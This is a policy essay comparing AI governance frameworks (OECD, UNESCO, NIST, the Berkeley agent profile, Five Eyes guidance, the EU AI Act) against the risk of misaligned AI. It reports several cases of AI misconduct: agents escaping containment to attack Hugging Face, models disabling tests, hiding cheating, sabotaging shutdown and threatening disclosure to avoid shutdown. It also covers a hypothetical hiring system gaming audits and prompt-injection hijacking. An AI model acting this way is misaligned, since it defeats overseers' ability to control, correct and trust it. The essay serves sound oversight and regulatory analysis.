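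The OECD's records show that misalignment fits awkwardly into the older categories. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, attributes the July attack to "malfunction and unauthorized use". A later entry, *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), refers to "malfunction and misuse". Yet no person had misused the agents to attack Hugging Face, and the agents were competently pursuing a goal nobody had given them. The entries contain AI-generated text and a disclaimer that they are not the OECD's official views, so they are weak evidence of what its member governments think.

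The safeguards in the UNESCO recommendation would not work if an AI system worked against them, because a human can make the final decision only if the system allows it. The safeguards in the OECD principles might still work if whoever applies the clause on stopping a system builds the controls outside that system.

A system that behaves differently when tested could pass the tests under both texts. The OECD lists testing as a phase of an AI system's lifecycle but prescribes no particular test. UNESCO asks for broad testing of systems that may threaten human rights, "including in real-world conditions if needed", and for external review. Realistic conditions make a test harder for a system to recognise. But UNESCO designed these assessments to find problems such as discrimination, and a biased hiring tool usually shows the same bias whether or not it is being tested.

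Both texts do well to set duties that begin before release. The OECD principles apply risk management to every phase from planning and design onwards, and the UNESCO recommendation starts with research. Both therefore cover a prototype that a company never means to sell, although UNESCO ties its testing provision to market release. Their weakness is that no regulator can enforce them.

The OECD principles call for mechanisms to stop an AI system, but do not assign anyone to use them or to warn outsiders once control has failed. The UNESCO recommendation asks states to investigate harms, provide redress and protect whistle-blowers, but not to contain a system that is out of control.

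### The argument from human responsibility

The best reason for treating AI as an instrument is that it keeps people accountable. Under UNESCO's approach, liability for anything based on an AI system's decisions must "always ultimately be attributable to AI actors", meaning the people and organisations involved in its life cycle. An agency whose fraud-scoring software discriminated could not escape responsibility by arguing that no human had decided to discriminate. That excuse might be easier to make under a framework that described AI systems as independent agents.

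The reaction to the July incident gives this worry some support. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the agents as three successive "AI civilisations". Ann Dooms, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, criticised this as an anthropomorphic framing that OpenAI had encouraged. Describing the agents as civilisations draws attention away from the company's decisions to switch off their filters and let the tests continue after an alert. In 2021, UNESCO had asked states to raise awareness of anthropomorphic language about AI.

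But a text can describe an AI system as a source of danger and still hold its makers responsible. Many legal systems make the owner of a dangerous animal liable for what it does because the animal can act without being told to. *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, by the security company Recorded Future, blames governance while also describing the attack as the first known case of a model apparently carrying out an entire cyberattack independently. The OECD's revised principles likewise provide for undesired behaviour by AI systems and make the people behind those systems accountable.

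Naming misalignment as a risk may even strengthen responsibility. A developer whose agents attack another company would have a much weaker claim that nobody could have foreseen it if a framework had listed such behaviour as something to expect and prepare for. The argument from responsibility is a good reason to deny AI systems legal personality, as UNESCO does, but not to leave misalignment off a list of risks.

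### Present harms and future risks

Another argument for the instrument view is that regulators have limited staff and money, so working on hypothetical rogue systems leaves them less time to address unfair welfare or hiring decisions. UNESCO's preamble warns of bias, discrimination, inequality and exclusion, which already affect people when institutions use AI to make decisions about them. The argument was especially persuasive while most evidence of misalignment came from staged experiments.

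People who worry more about future risks think the evidence has moved in their favour. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, has considered loss of control the world's most pressing problem since 2016. Its *'Warning shots' for AI* maintains that loss of control could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years and that once-theoretical arguments "are now being borne out by reality". The July incident is better evidence for the second claim than for the first.

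The incident also blurs the division between present harms and future risks, because misalignment is now both. Discrimination still affects far more people today. The argument for giving priority to loss of control anyway is that it could be severe and permanent, whereas an authority can correct a biased system and compensate its victims. How much weight this argument deserves depends on how likely such a loss is, and researchers do not have a reliable estimate.

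Governments can address both the social harms of AI and the risk of losing control of it. The United Nations panel's July report covers misinformation and the risk of losing control of increasingly autonomous and deceptive systems, according to Business Standard (2026). When the United Nations presented the report, it drew attention to displaced workers and widening inequality. By September the panel had also published a brief on misalignment and the Hugging Face attack, which UNRIC, a UN information centre, lists among its resources. UNESCO has not updated its recommendation to match. OECD's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a policy database entry updated in May, still describes the 2021 text.

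Some safeguards, such as external reviewers, traceable records and protected whistle-blowers, can expose both discriminatory and misaligned systems. Testing for the two problems creates more competition for resources, because a bias audit compares how a system treats different groups of people, while a misalignment test has to find out whether the system behaves differently when it detects no monitoring. An agency that can afford only one of these tests will get little help from the OECD principles or the UNESCO recommendation in choosing between them.

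## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework and its guidance for agents

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework turns broad principles like the OECD's into a procedure that a company or agency can follow when deciding which AI risks to test for. NIST wrote it before AI agents were in wide use, and it makes no provision for a system that works against its operators. Since then, NIST, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and the cybersecurity agencies of five countries have published work on agents. Much of it treats an agent as software that outsiders may hijack, but some of it covers the possibility that an agent may act against its users without an outsider's help.

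### The 2023 framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary and applies to any sector. It defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. Those consequences can harm individuals, groups, organisations, society or the environment. Each organisation decides how much risk it will accept, so a company with a high tolerance could follow every step and still run a dangerous system.

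NIST lists seven traits of trustworthy AI. A system should work accurately and reliably, avoid endangering people, withstand attacks and faults, protect privacy, and treat people fairly, which includes keeping harmful bias in check. Its makers should be open about it and answer for it, and people should be able to understand how it works and what its outputs mean. A misaligned system might well fall short on safety or reliability, but no trait directly concerns whether a system pursues the goals its developers intended. NIST defines an AI system as one that produces outputs "for a given set of objectives", as if somebody always supplies the objectives. When NIST writes about alignment with "intended aim and values", it means aligning people's decisions about how to design and use AI.

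The practical part of the framework, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), has four functions:

- **Govern:** the organisation sets its policies and decides who is responsible for what.
- **Map:** it describes the system's purpose, its setting and the people it could affect.
- **Measure:** it tests the system and tracks the risks it has mapped.
- **Manage:** it decides whether to go ahead, which risks to treat first and how to respond when something goes wrong.

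The functions break down into 72 numbered outcomes. Organisations can choose the ones that suit them, and NIST does not intend the outcomes as a checklist.

### Switching a system off

Manage 2.4, the outcome most relevant to misalignment, calls for mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or outcomes are "inconsistent with intended use". Like the OECD's phrase "undesired behaviour", this wording does not specify a cause, so it covers an agent that pursues the wrong goal as well as one that breaks down. NIST also asks organisations to assign responsibility for switching the system off, a step the OECD principles do not include.

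Clearly assigned responsibility might have helped OpenAI on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. On-call staff that day saw no need to stop a run whose agents were using a shared server as a message board. Someone would still have had to judge whether the message board increased risk. myctrl.tools' *MANAGE-2.4*, a guide to the provision, notes that a departure from intended use does not always do so.

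Manage 2.4 also assumes that the system will not resist being shut down. NIST asks organisations to show that a system "can fail safely", particularly when it operates beyond the limits of its knowledge. This is a sensible test for a system that does not know what to do, but it is less useful for one that knows what its operators want and does something else. NIST does not ask organisations to test whether they can shut down such a system.

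The provisions on human roles are looser. Organisations should define who does what when people and AI systems work together (Govern 3.2), and should define, assess and document their processes for human oversight (Map 3.5). Neither provision sets a minimum level of oversight, so a company could arguably satisfy both by documenting that a person looks at an agent's work once a week. NIST accepts arrangements that range from fully manual to fully autonomous, and *Mind The Gap* observes that NIST has no separate definition of agentic AI.

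### The generative AI profile

A profile adapts the framework to a particular technology or setting. NIST published one for generative AI in 2024, with twelve risks that such systems create or make worse. Five concern harmful content or attacks:

- information that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- obscene or abusive content
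- threats to information integrity, such as disinformation
- threats to information security, such as easier hacking

Two more risks, confabulation (confident false statements) and harmful bias, are faults in the system's output. The others are data privacy, intellectual property, environmental impact, flaws in third-party components, and "human-AI configuration", which covers people trusting a system too much or treating it as human.

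None of the twelve risks in NIST's profile concerns a system with goals of its own. NIST limited the profile to risks with existing empirical evidence and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. That rule was reasonable in 2024, but by December 2026 misalignment would qualify under it. NIST is revising the 2023 framework and could add the risk.

### Hijacked and misaligned agents

An agent with access to a company's systems can do the same damage whether an outsider has hijacked it or it is misaligned and acts without any outsider's involvement. An attacker may hijack an agent by stealing its credentials or by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email.

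Some defences, such as tight limits on an agent's permissions, work whether the agent is hijacked or misaligned, but others work only against hijacking. Filters that remove hidden instructions don't stop an agent that misbehaves without them. A company can check cryptographically that an agent is running the expected, unmodified code, but a misaligned agent will pass because nobody has tampered with it.

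After a hijacking, the company can recover by closing the attacker's way in and restoring a clean copy of the agent. This wouldn't fix a misaligned agent, because a clean copy would have the same fault as the original.

### Assessing a coding agent

Suppose a software company gives an AI agent access to its code and asks it to fix bugs. The company counts a bug as fixed when automated tests pass, and uses NIST's framework to assess the agent.

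The agent might simply make an error, such as misreading a date format in the billing program and charging some customers twice. Ordinary testing has a good chance of catching this, because NIST asks the company to test the agent in conditions similar to real use (Measure 2.3). If the tests miss the error, customers will complain, and NIST also asks the company to give them a way to do so (Measure 3.3).

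An attacker might instead hijack the agent by writing a bug report with a hidden instruction to send the company's passwords to an outside address. Tests of how well the agent fixes bugs would not reveal this weakness, since the agent works normally until it reads such a report. The company could find the weakness when it evaluates security and resilience (Measure 2.7), provided its testers plant similar instructions and check whether the agent follows them.

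Or the agent might game its tests. For example, it might fail to fix a bug and then disable the test that detects it, so that everything passes. Measure 2.5, under which the company demonstrates that the agent is valid and reliable, would then yield an excellent score, and the security evaluation would find no intruder. The most useful step is Measure 2.13, under which the company evaluates whether its own tests are effective. Staff who read the agent's changes as well as its scores would see the disabled test. NIST warned in 2023 that measurements can be "gamed", but it did not mention that the system under test might do the gaming.

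Real models have done something similar. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman, of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), searched the logs of past evaluations for cheating. In at least 0.2% of logs from a benchmark of real software bugs, some models passed by disabling checks. In at least 4.8% of logs from a cybersecurity benchmark, models succeeded by crashing the target server instead of exploiting the intended weakness.

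A more careful agent might leave the tests alone during the assessment and start disabling them afterwards. No test before release would reveal that, so the company would have to rely on monitoring the agent in production (Measure 2.4). It could not rely on asking the agent. According to CyberScoop, the UK AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that every model it had tested for cheating attempted it, and that models did not reliably admit it when asked. The models often left the cheating out of their written reasoning too. Under Manage 2.4, the company could switch off the agent in any of these cases, but only after somebody had noticed the problem.

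### NIST's later work on agents

CAISI counts it as cheating when a model exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators implemented it. In a background page to the same work, NIST explains that it judges cheating by the evaluator's intent and does not try to establish whether the model understood that it was breaking the rules. This is practical because evaluators can act without first settling what the model wanted. It also makes cheating mainly a measurement problem, to be solved with clearer rules and fewer loopholes. But many of OpenAI's agents broke a clear rule in July. NIST does call models' willingness to violate the spirit of instructions a separate and important issue.

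The background page also describes two findings that resemble the July incident. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic gave models impossible versions of common benchmarks, and some leading models cheated in most cases. The evaluation company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When it blocked their access to Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, their performance fell by about 15%.

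*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026) draws on 87 papers and three workshops that CAISI held with outside experts and federal agencies. It sorts monitoring into six kinds, covering a system's functions, infrastructure, human users, security, legal compliance and large-scale effects. Detecting deceptive behaviour is the only barrier it lists specifically for security monitoring, which it defines in terms of attacks and misuse. One workshop participant asked whether a model might be "attempting to subvert the monitoring setup it is under".

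A NIST publication therefore acknowledges that an AI system may be an adversary to its own monitors. But it reports this only as a difficulty that experts raised, and does not advise organisations how to address it. Rao and colleagues also limit their report to systems at least partly in operational use, which excludes internal evaluations like the one in July.

According to ExecutiveGov, NIST launched an initiative on agents in February 2026 to promote industry-led standards, open protocols and research into agent security and identity. Reliable identities would help investigators work out which agent took an action, but would not make the agent less likely to take it. In August, NIST published a draft on how to design evaluations, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), and took comments until October.

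### The Berkeley profile

In February 2026, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published a profile extending NIST's framework to agents, written by Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman and four colleagues. According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), they argue that approaches built around models cannot adequately deal with systems that make independent decisions.

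The profile treats the agent itself as a possible adversary. *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026), a critical commentary from Stanford Law School, lists subversion of oversight, self-replication and collusion between agents among the risks the profile covers. Because agents have shown they can behave subversively, the Berkeley researchers advise organisations not to trust them, though without assuming that agents are malicious.

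For Manage 2.4, the researchers recommend an automatic shutdown when an agent crosses set thresholds, a manual shutdown as a last resort, and safeguards to stop the agent from bypassing either. They cite evidence that models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 out of 100 tests. For Map 3.5, where NIST asks only for a documented process, they propose that a person check on an agent after it has worked unsupervised for a set time, made a set number of calls to other software, or asked for something outside its scope.

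### The Five Eyes guidance

Cybersecurity agencies from all five countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) wrote the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026). It advises organisations that build or use agents.

Much of the guidance for agents concerns hijacking. In one scenario, an attacker takes over a minor tool that a purchasing agent uses and gains the agent's power to approve payments. Even the entry on "rogue agents" is about agents that someone has compromised, for example through stolen credentials or tampering.

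The agencies' section on behaviour, however, describes agents that go wrong without an attacker. An agent tasked with maximising a system's uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts. Agents may also behave differently during evaluations, conceal vulnerabilities they discover, or misrepresent their actions to avoid shutdown. The agencies plan for some of the things an adversary would do, although they do not use that word, and they recommend isolating agents in case one behaves "unexpectedly or maliciously".

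In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) applied this part of the guidance to a real case. ABC News had reported that an AI assistant changed an Australian gym's booking system without approval to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change. The agency attributed the incident to goal misalignment and did not mention an attacker.

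Several of the recommended safeguards do not depend on the agent's cooperation. Designers or operators, rather than the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges or write to their logs, and organisations should regularly test whether agents can get past monitors, filters and human reviewers. Denying agents write access to their logs might not have stopped the trick that OpenAI's agents used, in which a transcript showed one command while a different one ran. The agencies also recommend several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against system logs, which would have a better chance of exposing the trick.

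The agencies make a weaker recommendation when they suggest that several agents could jointly approve actions of moderate risk, with a human added when the stakes are high. This works best when the agents fail independently. In July, most of the agents on the message board were copies of one model, and one of them treated another's "GO" as permission to run unauthorised code. The agencies' advice to require cryptographic signatures on authorised commands would address that problem better, since the "GO" would have carried no valid signature.

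They conclude that, until security practices and standards mature, organisations "should assume that agentic AI systems may behave unexpectedly". They also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and prioritising containment and reversibility over efficiency. "Unexpectedly" covers errors, hijacking and misalignment, which suits an operator who may not know which to expect. But assuming that an agent may behave unexpectedly is weaker than assuming that it will work against the operator. An agent trying to get around a company's defences will look for small gaps that accidents may never expose.

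### Can approval checkpoints work?

Stanford Law School's commentary praises the Berkeley researchers for treating agents as untrusted but argues that their controls don't fully apply that assumption. An agent writing a report may search for material, call other software, delegate part of the work and revise the result in one continuous run. It may already have made the important decisions by the time it reaches a threshold, such as a set number of calls.

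The commentary finds similar problems with shutdown and permissions. Stopping one agent does not stop the others it has started, and permissions set in advance fit poorly with agents whose scope changes as they work. The Berkeley researchers also recommend shutdown mechanisms, but they don't explain how these would work on an agent that tries to get around them.

The criticism of thresholds is sound, but approval need not depend on the agent pausing. Even an agent that plans continuously affects outside systems through individual calls to other software, and that software can block a call until a person approves it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend this for high-impact actions. They also recommend issuing credentials for such actions only when needed, so that an agent cannot proceed without approval. The Stanford commentary itself proposes a human approval gate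 before sensitive actions, so its disagreement with Berkeley is largely about where to put the checkpoints. Berkeley's checkpoint for requests outside an agent's scope could also work this way if the software held each request until someone reviewed it.

These gates also have limits. Someone has to decide in advance which actions are sensitive. The July agents began to coordinate by leaving a message in a folder name, which few people would have included. Those agents also found working credentials on the open internet, so withholding credentials would not have been enough. *AI Security Priorities* recommends assessing an agent's whole sequence of plans and actions, which would help catch a harmful plan made of harmless-looking steps. That takes more work than approving single actions, and a person reviewing hundreds of requests a day may stop reading them carefully.

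### Before release and after failure

NIST's framework applies from the design stage onwards, so it covers prototypes that a company never releases. But it treats testing as a way to discover risks and gives little guidance for when the test itself is the danger, as it was in July. The Five Eyes agencies address this danger more directly by recommending isolated environments for testing agents. OpenAI had such environments, but the shared package server connected them.

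After an incident, NIST asks organisations to follow procedures for previously unknown risks (Manage 2.3) and to inform the people affected (Manage 4.3). Hugging Face would have had a strong claim to be informed by OpenAI, but OpenAI had not noticed the break-in and so could not report it. The framework is voluntary, so NIST could not have penalised a failure to report. The Berkeley profile and the Five Eyes guidance are not binding either. For US companies, enforceable duties come from laws such as California's SB 53.

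The Five Eyes agencies tell organisations to prepare to "detect, contain and recover from agent compromise" and to be able to return to "known-good agent behaviours". This is good advice after a hijacking, but if the model itself is misaligned, an earlier version may have the same fault. The organisation may then have to keep the agent switched off until the developer can fix the model.

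## The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act is binding, and companies that break it face fines. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Lawmakers modelled much of it on product-safety law, under which a manufacturer decides what a product is for, ensures it is safe for that use and answers for its defects. Apart from a few outright bans, the strictest of these rules cover what the Act calls high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Lawmakers added a separate chapter on general-purpose models late in the negotiations. The high-risk rules do not apply yet, because an amendment in July 2026 postponed them.

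### Classification by purpose

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out two reasons a system can be high-risk. The system may be a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an independent safety assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do. Or its provider may intend it for a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including employment, education and the administration of justice.

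Classification therefore depends largely on a system's intended purpose. *Article 3* defines this as the use "intended by the provider", as described in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its work.

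*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) observes that high-risk status depends on where people use an agent, not on how it is built. An agent is high-risk when it ranks job applicants but usually not when it runs an ordinary company's servers, even though it could do more damage there if it worked against its operators. The agents that attacked Hugging Face would have fallen outside these rules because a hacking benchmark is not a listed high-risk use and OpenAI never put the prototype on the market.

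The controllability assumption is already present when systems are sorted by purpose, before any safeguard applies. Sorting by purpose works well if the danger comes from what people use a system for, but a misaligned model may pose the same danger in every use.

### Managing risk and testing performance

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout a system's life. The provider must identify the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. It must also evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Once the system is on the market, the provider must consider any further risks that monitoring reveals.

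This wording is broad enough to cover misalignment. Article 9 does not restrict which causes of risk count, and Recital 65, an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble, includes risks from a system's interaction with its environment. After July 2026, an AI agent's provider would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen the agent breaking its instructions.

However, Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. A provider might argue that misalignment falls outside the article because nobody knows how to reliably train it out of a model. This argument is weak for an agent, because the provider can restrict its permissions, but stronger for a system that does harm only through its recommendations and has no permissions to restrict.

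The testing requirement has a more practical weakness. Providers must test a system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to its intended purpose. Fixing the metrics in advance prevents a provider from choosing whichever ones look best after seeing the results, but a system can learn to score well on fixed metrics without doing the job.

Article 15 adds requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A system must withstand "errors, faults or inconsistencies", for instance by having a backup, and must resist "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter its behaviour. These rules cover accidents and outside attackers, but not a system that competently pursues the wrong goal. The Act also defines performance as a system's "ability" to achieve its intended purpose, but a system able to rank applicants fairly may still not do so.

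Article 15 comes closest to addressing misalignment, because it requires systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. A system that behaves well only during tests would breach this rule, but someone would have to notice that it behaves differently in use.

Even an agent's accuracy is difficult to measure. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives the example of an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance. The agent has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, so there may be no single correct decision to measure it against.

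### Human oversight and the stop button

Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. The Act describes in some detail what the overseer should be able to do:

- "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance
- interpret its output correctly
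- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output"
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The provider can build the necessary oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The Act's oversight requirement is more demanding than the OECD's clause on stopping a system or NIST's Manage 2.4, because it covers what the overseer needs to know as well as the power to intervene.

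The overseer's powers are useful only if the overseer can tell when something is wrong. Gardhouse and colleagues criticise Article 14 because it "(naively)" assumes that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and that halting the agent or reversing its actions is technically feasible. Somebody must specify in advance what should trigger an automatic shutdown. If an agent has already done something irreversible, there may be no safe state to return to.

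A system could also pressure the person who can shut it down, which even a perfectly working stop button would not prevent. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment in which a model in a simulated company read emails showing that managers planned to shut it down. The model threatened to disclose personal information unless they cancelled the shutdown.

Lawmakers recognised that human oversight can fail when they mentioned automation bias in the Act, but they attributed the failure to the overseer. Awareness of the bias may help a recruiter catch an ordinary error, but it helps less if training has taught the system to produce answers that recruiters find convincing. *Automation bias in the AI Act* instead criticises the Act for placing the duty to enable awareness on providers and for not adequately addressing design and context as causes of the bias.

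Deployers have fewer duties than providers, although they are closest to the system in use. They must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system's operation, suspend it when certain risks arise, and assign competent people to oversee it. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, it is unclear whether they must also carry out the oversight measures the provider has specified.

Article 14 can also be read more strictly. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that oversight which only reacts to what agents do has structural limits, while the Act requires oversight to be effective. If reacting is not enough, providers would have to design systems so that people can also oversee them in advance. On this reading, a provider could not comply by fitting a stop button to an agent that can get around it. That would remove much of Article 14's assumption that systems are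 controllable, but regulators and courts have yet to settle how strictly to interpret "effectively".

### Separating oversight from control

Part of the problem is that people use "oversight" for two different activities. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight. Control prevents failures through operational measures taken before or while a system runs, such as a stop button. Oversight detects failures, remedies them or creates incentives to avoid them, either by reviewing what has happened, as in an audit of last month's decisions, or through management and policy.

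Control requires either clearly defined limits on what the system may do or a person who can judge its actions as they happen. Oversight requires people who understand the system and can detect its failures. To prevent harm from a failure, somebody generally has to detect it and then be able to control the system.

Manheim and Homewood argue that these conditions are sometimes impossible to meet. Some systems act too fast for a person to intervene. When a language model changes the code of a complex program, even the program's developers often do not understand the effects well enough to supervise the changes in real time. Adding a person to approve each step may then provide only the appearance of oversight.

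They also object that the Act treats human oversight as effective without giving evidence or defining what oversight requires, which leaves standards bodies to work out the details. They propose instead that developers make a case that their supervision is sufficient for each risk, documenting the conditions it depends on and the ways it could fail. If no existing method was good enough, developers would have to say so.

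Their paper is a conceptual review and does not test whether this documentation would improve safety. The documentation would still strengthen Article 14, because a provider would have to show that an overseer could detect the failures that matter. Evidence only from a cooperative system would visibly fall short of that requirement.

### A hiring system that games its audits

The European Commission gives software that ranks job applicants as an example of a high-risk system, even when recruiters can override its rankings. Suppose auditors test one company's software for bias with pairs of invented CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, and the company keeps retraining the software until it passes.

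The software learns to recognise the invented CVs, which are tidier than real ones, and ranks each pair equally. It ranks real applicants by how closely they resemble people recruiters approved in the past, most of whom were young men. This happens because training rewarded fair results in the audit and, separately, rankings that recruiters liked.

Testing under Article 9 would probably miss the problem. The company identified discrimination as a foreseeable risk and chose a sensible metric, which the software met. Article 9 allows tests in real-world conditions but does not require them. The software's behaviour would breach Article 15's consistency rule, but the company's accuracy figures would come from similar tests and look good, and a security review would find no attacker.

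The human overseer required by Article 14 might not do better. A recruiter who sees five plausible candidates at the top of the list has little reason to look for better ones near the bottom. The override and the stop button would both work, but nothing would prompt the recruiter to use them.

Article 9's requirement that providers evaluate risks emerging from use offers the best chance of catching the problem. If the company compared real applicants' results by age and sex, it could find the pattern even though the software recognised the audits. It would need data from the employers, who know which applicants they interviewed and hired. Rejected applicants might also complain, since deployers must explain the system's role in decisions that significantly affect people. But an explanation based on the software's stated reasons might not reveal the actual reasons for a rejection.

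The Act would provide a response once somebody found the discrimination, because a malfunction that leads to a breach of EU duties protecting fundamental rights counts as a serious incident. The European Commission's draft guidelines of 23 September 2025 define a malfunction to include any function "not performing as intended" and list unexpected behaviour as an example. Like the OECD's "undesired behaviour", this wording applies whatever the cause.

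The Act would offer less protection if the software's hidden basis for choosing applicants were arbitrary rather than discriminatory. Software that gave higher scores to applications with a particular page layout might treat men and women equally and still reject the best applicants. A comparison of results by age and sex would show nothing wrong, and the company might have no serious incident to report.

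### The critique from alignment theory

Tlaie (2024), in *Using AI Alignment Theory to understand the potential pitfalls of regulatory frameworks*, describes a similar hiring system but places the problem in the law. Tlaie treats the Act as if it were an AI system whose stated objectives might differ from what its designers wanted. Lawmakers want fair and safe AI but must set requirements that companies can measure. Companies may then optimise for the requirements, much as an AI system exploits a scoring rule.

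In Tlaie's example, developers train a recruitment system to match CVs accurately to job descriptions and to score well on non-discrimination. The system comes to favour applicants who use the right buzzwords. It satisfies the metrics while overlooking better-qualified people who write their CVs differently.

The critique is useful because it applies even when a system isn't deceptive. Ordinary commercial pressure to pass an assessment can select for software that does well on the assessment and badly at the job. However, the evidence for the critique consists of hypothetical scenarios. Tlaie also expects the Act to secure hiring on merit, which goes beyond the Act's main aim of protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. An employer that hires whoever uses the most buzzwords may be making a poor business decision without violating anyone's rights.

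Tlaie's remedies include a rule that human reviewers should regularly audit a percentage of a recruitment system's decisions. This would help with the software that recognised invented CVs, provided the reviewers chose real applications at random and assessed them before seeing the rankings. If the reviewers chose the applications only after the software had ranked them, it could not treat the audited ones differently.

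### Does another chapter cover the dangerous systems?

Defenders of the Act's high-risk rules can argue that they were never meant to guard against an AI adversary. Product-safety law suits narrow systems because their makers can specify a task, test for it and fix defects. A program that only ranks CVs may discriminate, but it cannot break into a server or disable its stop button. Even Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's approach "arguably appropriate" for traditional AI. A separate chapter covers more powerful models and includes duties to assess and reduce systemic risk. The EU code of practice treats loss of control as one such risk.

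This division of labour is sensible, and it answers much of the criticism that the high-risk rules ignore resistance to shutdown. It is less convincing on testing. Volkswagen engineers programmed diesel cars to cheat in emissions tests, so some people knew about the cheating and there were documents to find. A narrow system trained to pass an audit could learn to cheat in a similar way without anyone at the company knowing.

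The defence is harder to assess when an employer uses an agent built on a general-purpose model. Suppose the agent can read applications, search the web, send emails and book interviews, and the employer asks it to find the best applicants. Sorting applications is a high-risk use, so *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper on testing agents' safety, concludes that someone must take on the duties of a high-risk provider. The difficulty is working out who that is.

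The rules could apply to the company that sells the agent. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, the Commission's draft guidelines treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses across all the relevant materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if other materials indicate that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. An employer also cannot avoid the rules by splitting the work among several agents. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), the guidelines treat agents that feed a decision-making system as part of one system.

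If the seller has properly excluded high-risk uses, the duties may pass to the employer. A lawyer quoted in CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* called these provisions a potential "massive time bomb". The article gives the example of a company whose staff use Microsoft's Copilot to screen CVs although Microsoft has forbidden it. The company has changed the system's intended purpose and may become its provider without realising it.

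The employer would then have to manage the agent's risks, show that it is robust and make effective oversight possible, although it did not train the model and cannot inspect it. In 2026 lawmakers partly addressed this problem by requiring the original provider to give the new provider technical documentation, information about known failure modes and some access for testing. But this duty does not apply if the original provider "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. An employer that ignores such a warning takes on the provider's duties but has no right to the help it needs to fulfil them.

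The chapter on general-purpose models only partly fills the gap. Model developers must give companies that build on their models the information they need to comply, but Gardhouse and colleagues judge the disclosure rules too vague to support close oversight of agents. The systemic-risk duties concern large-scale harm, so an agent that deceives one employer's auditors would not clearly trigger them, though the same tendency in a widely used model might. Model developers also cannot foresee every risk that arises when another company gives a model tools and access to its systems.

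The two chapters would work better together if the developer had to test for such tendencies and report the results to whoever became the high-risk provider. That provider could then limit the agent's access and design checks that did not rely on the agent's honesty.

### The 2026 amendments

The EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028.

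Lawmakers gave two practical reasons for the delay: standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that providers would use to show compliance, and member states were late in setting up authorities and assessment procedures. The Commission had proposed tying the start date to the availability of standards, but the European Parliament and the Council, which represents member states' governments, insisted on fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

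The amendments also changed who supervises some agents. The Commission's AI Office will be the sole supervisor of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. This should make it easier to connect a fault in an agent to a fault in its model. The change does not help when an employer or another software company builds an agent on somebody else's model, because the agent and the model may have different supervisors.

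The amendments left the wording of Articles 9 and 14 unchanged but made the definition of a safety function depend more on the provider's intentions. A system now performs a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that a system can still count as a safety component if its failure would endanger people, so a provider cannot always exempt a dangerous system by describing it as a convenience.

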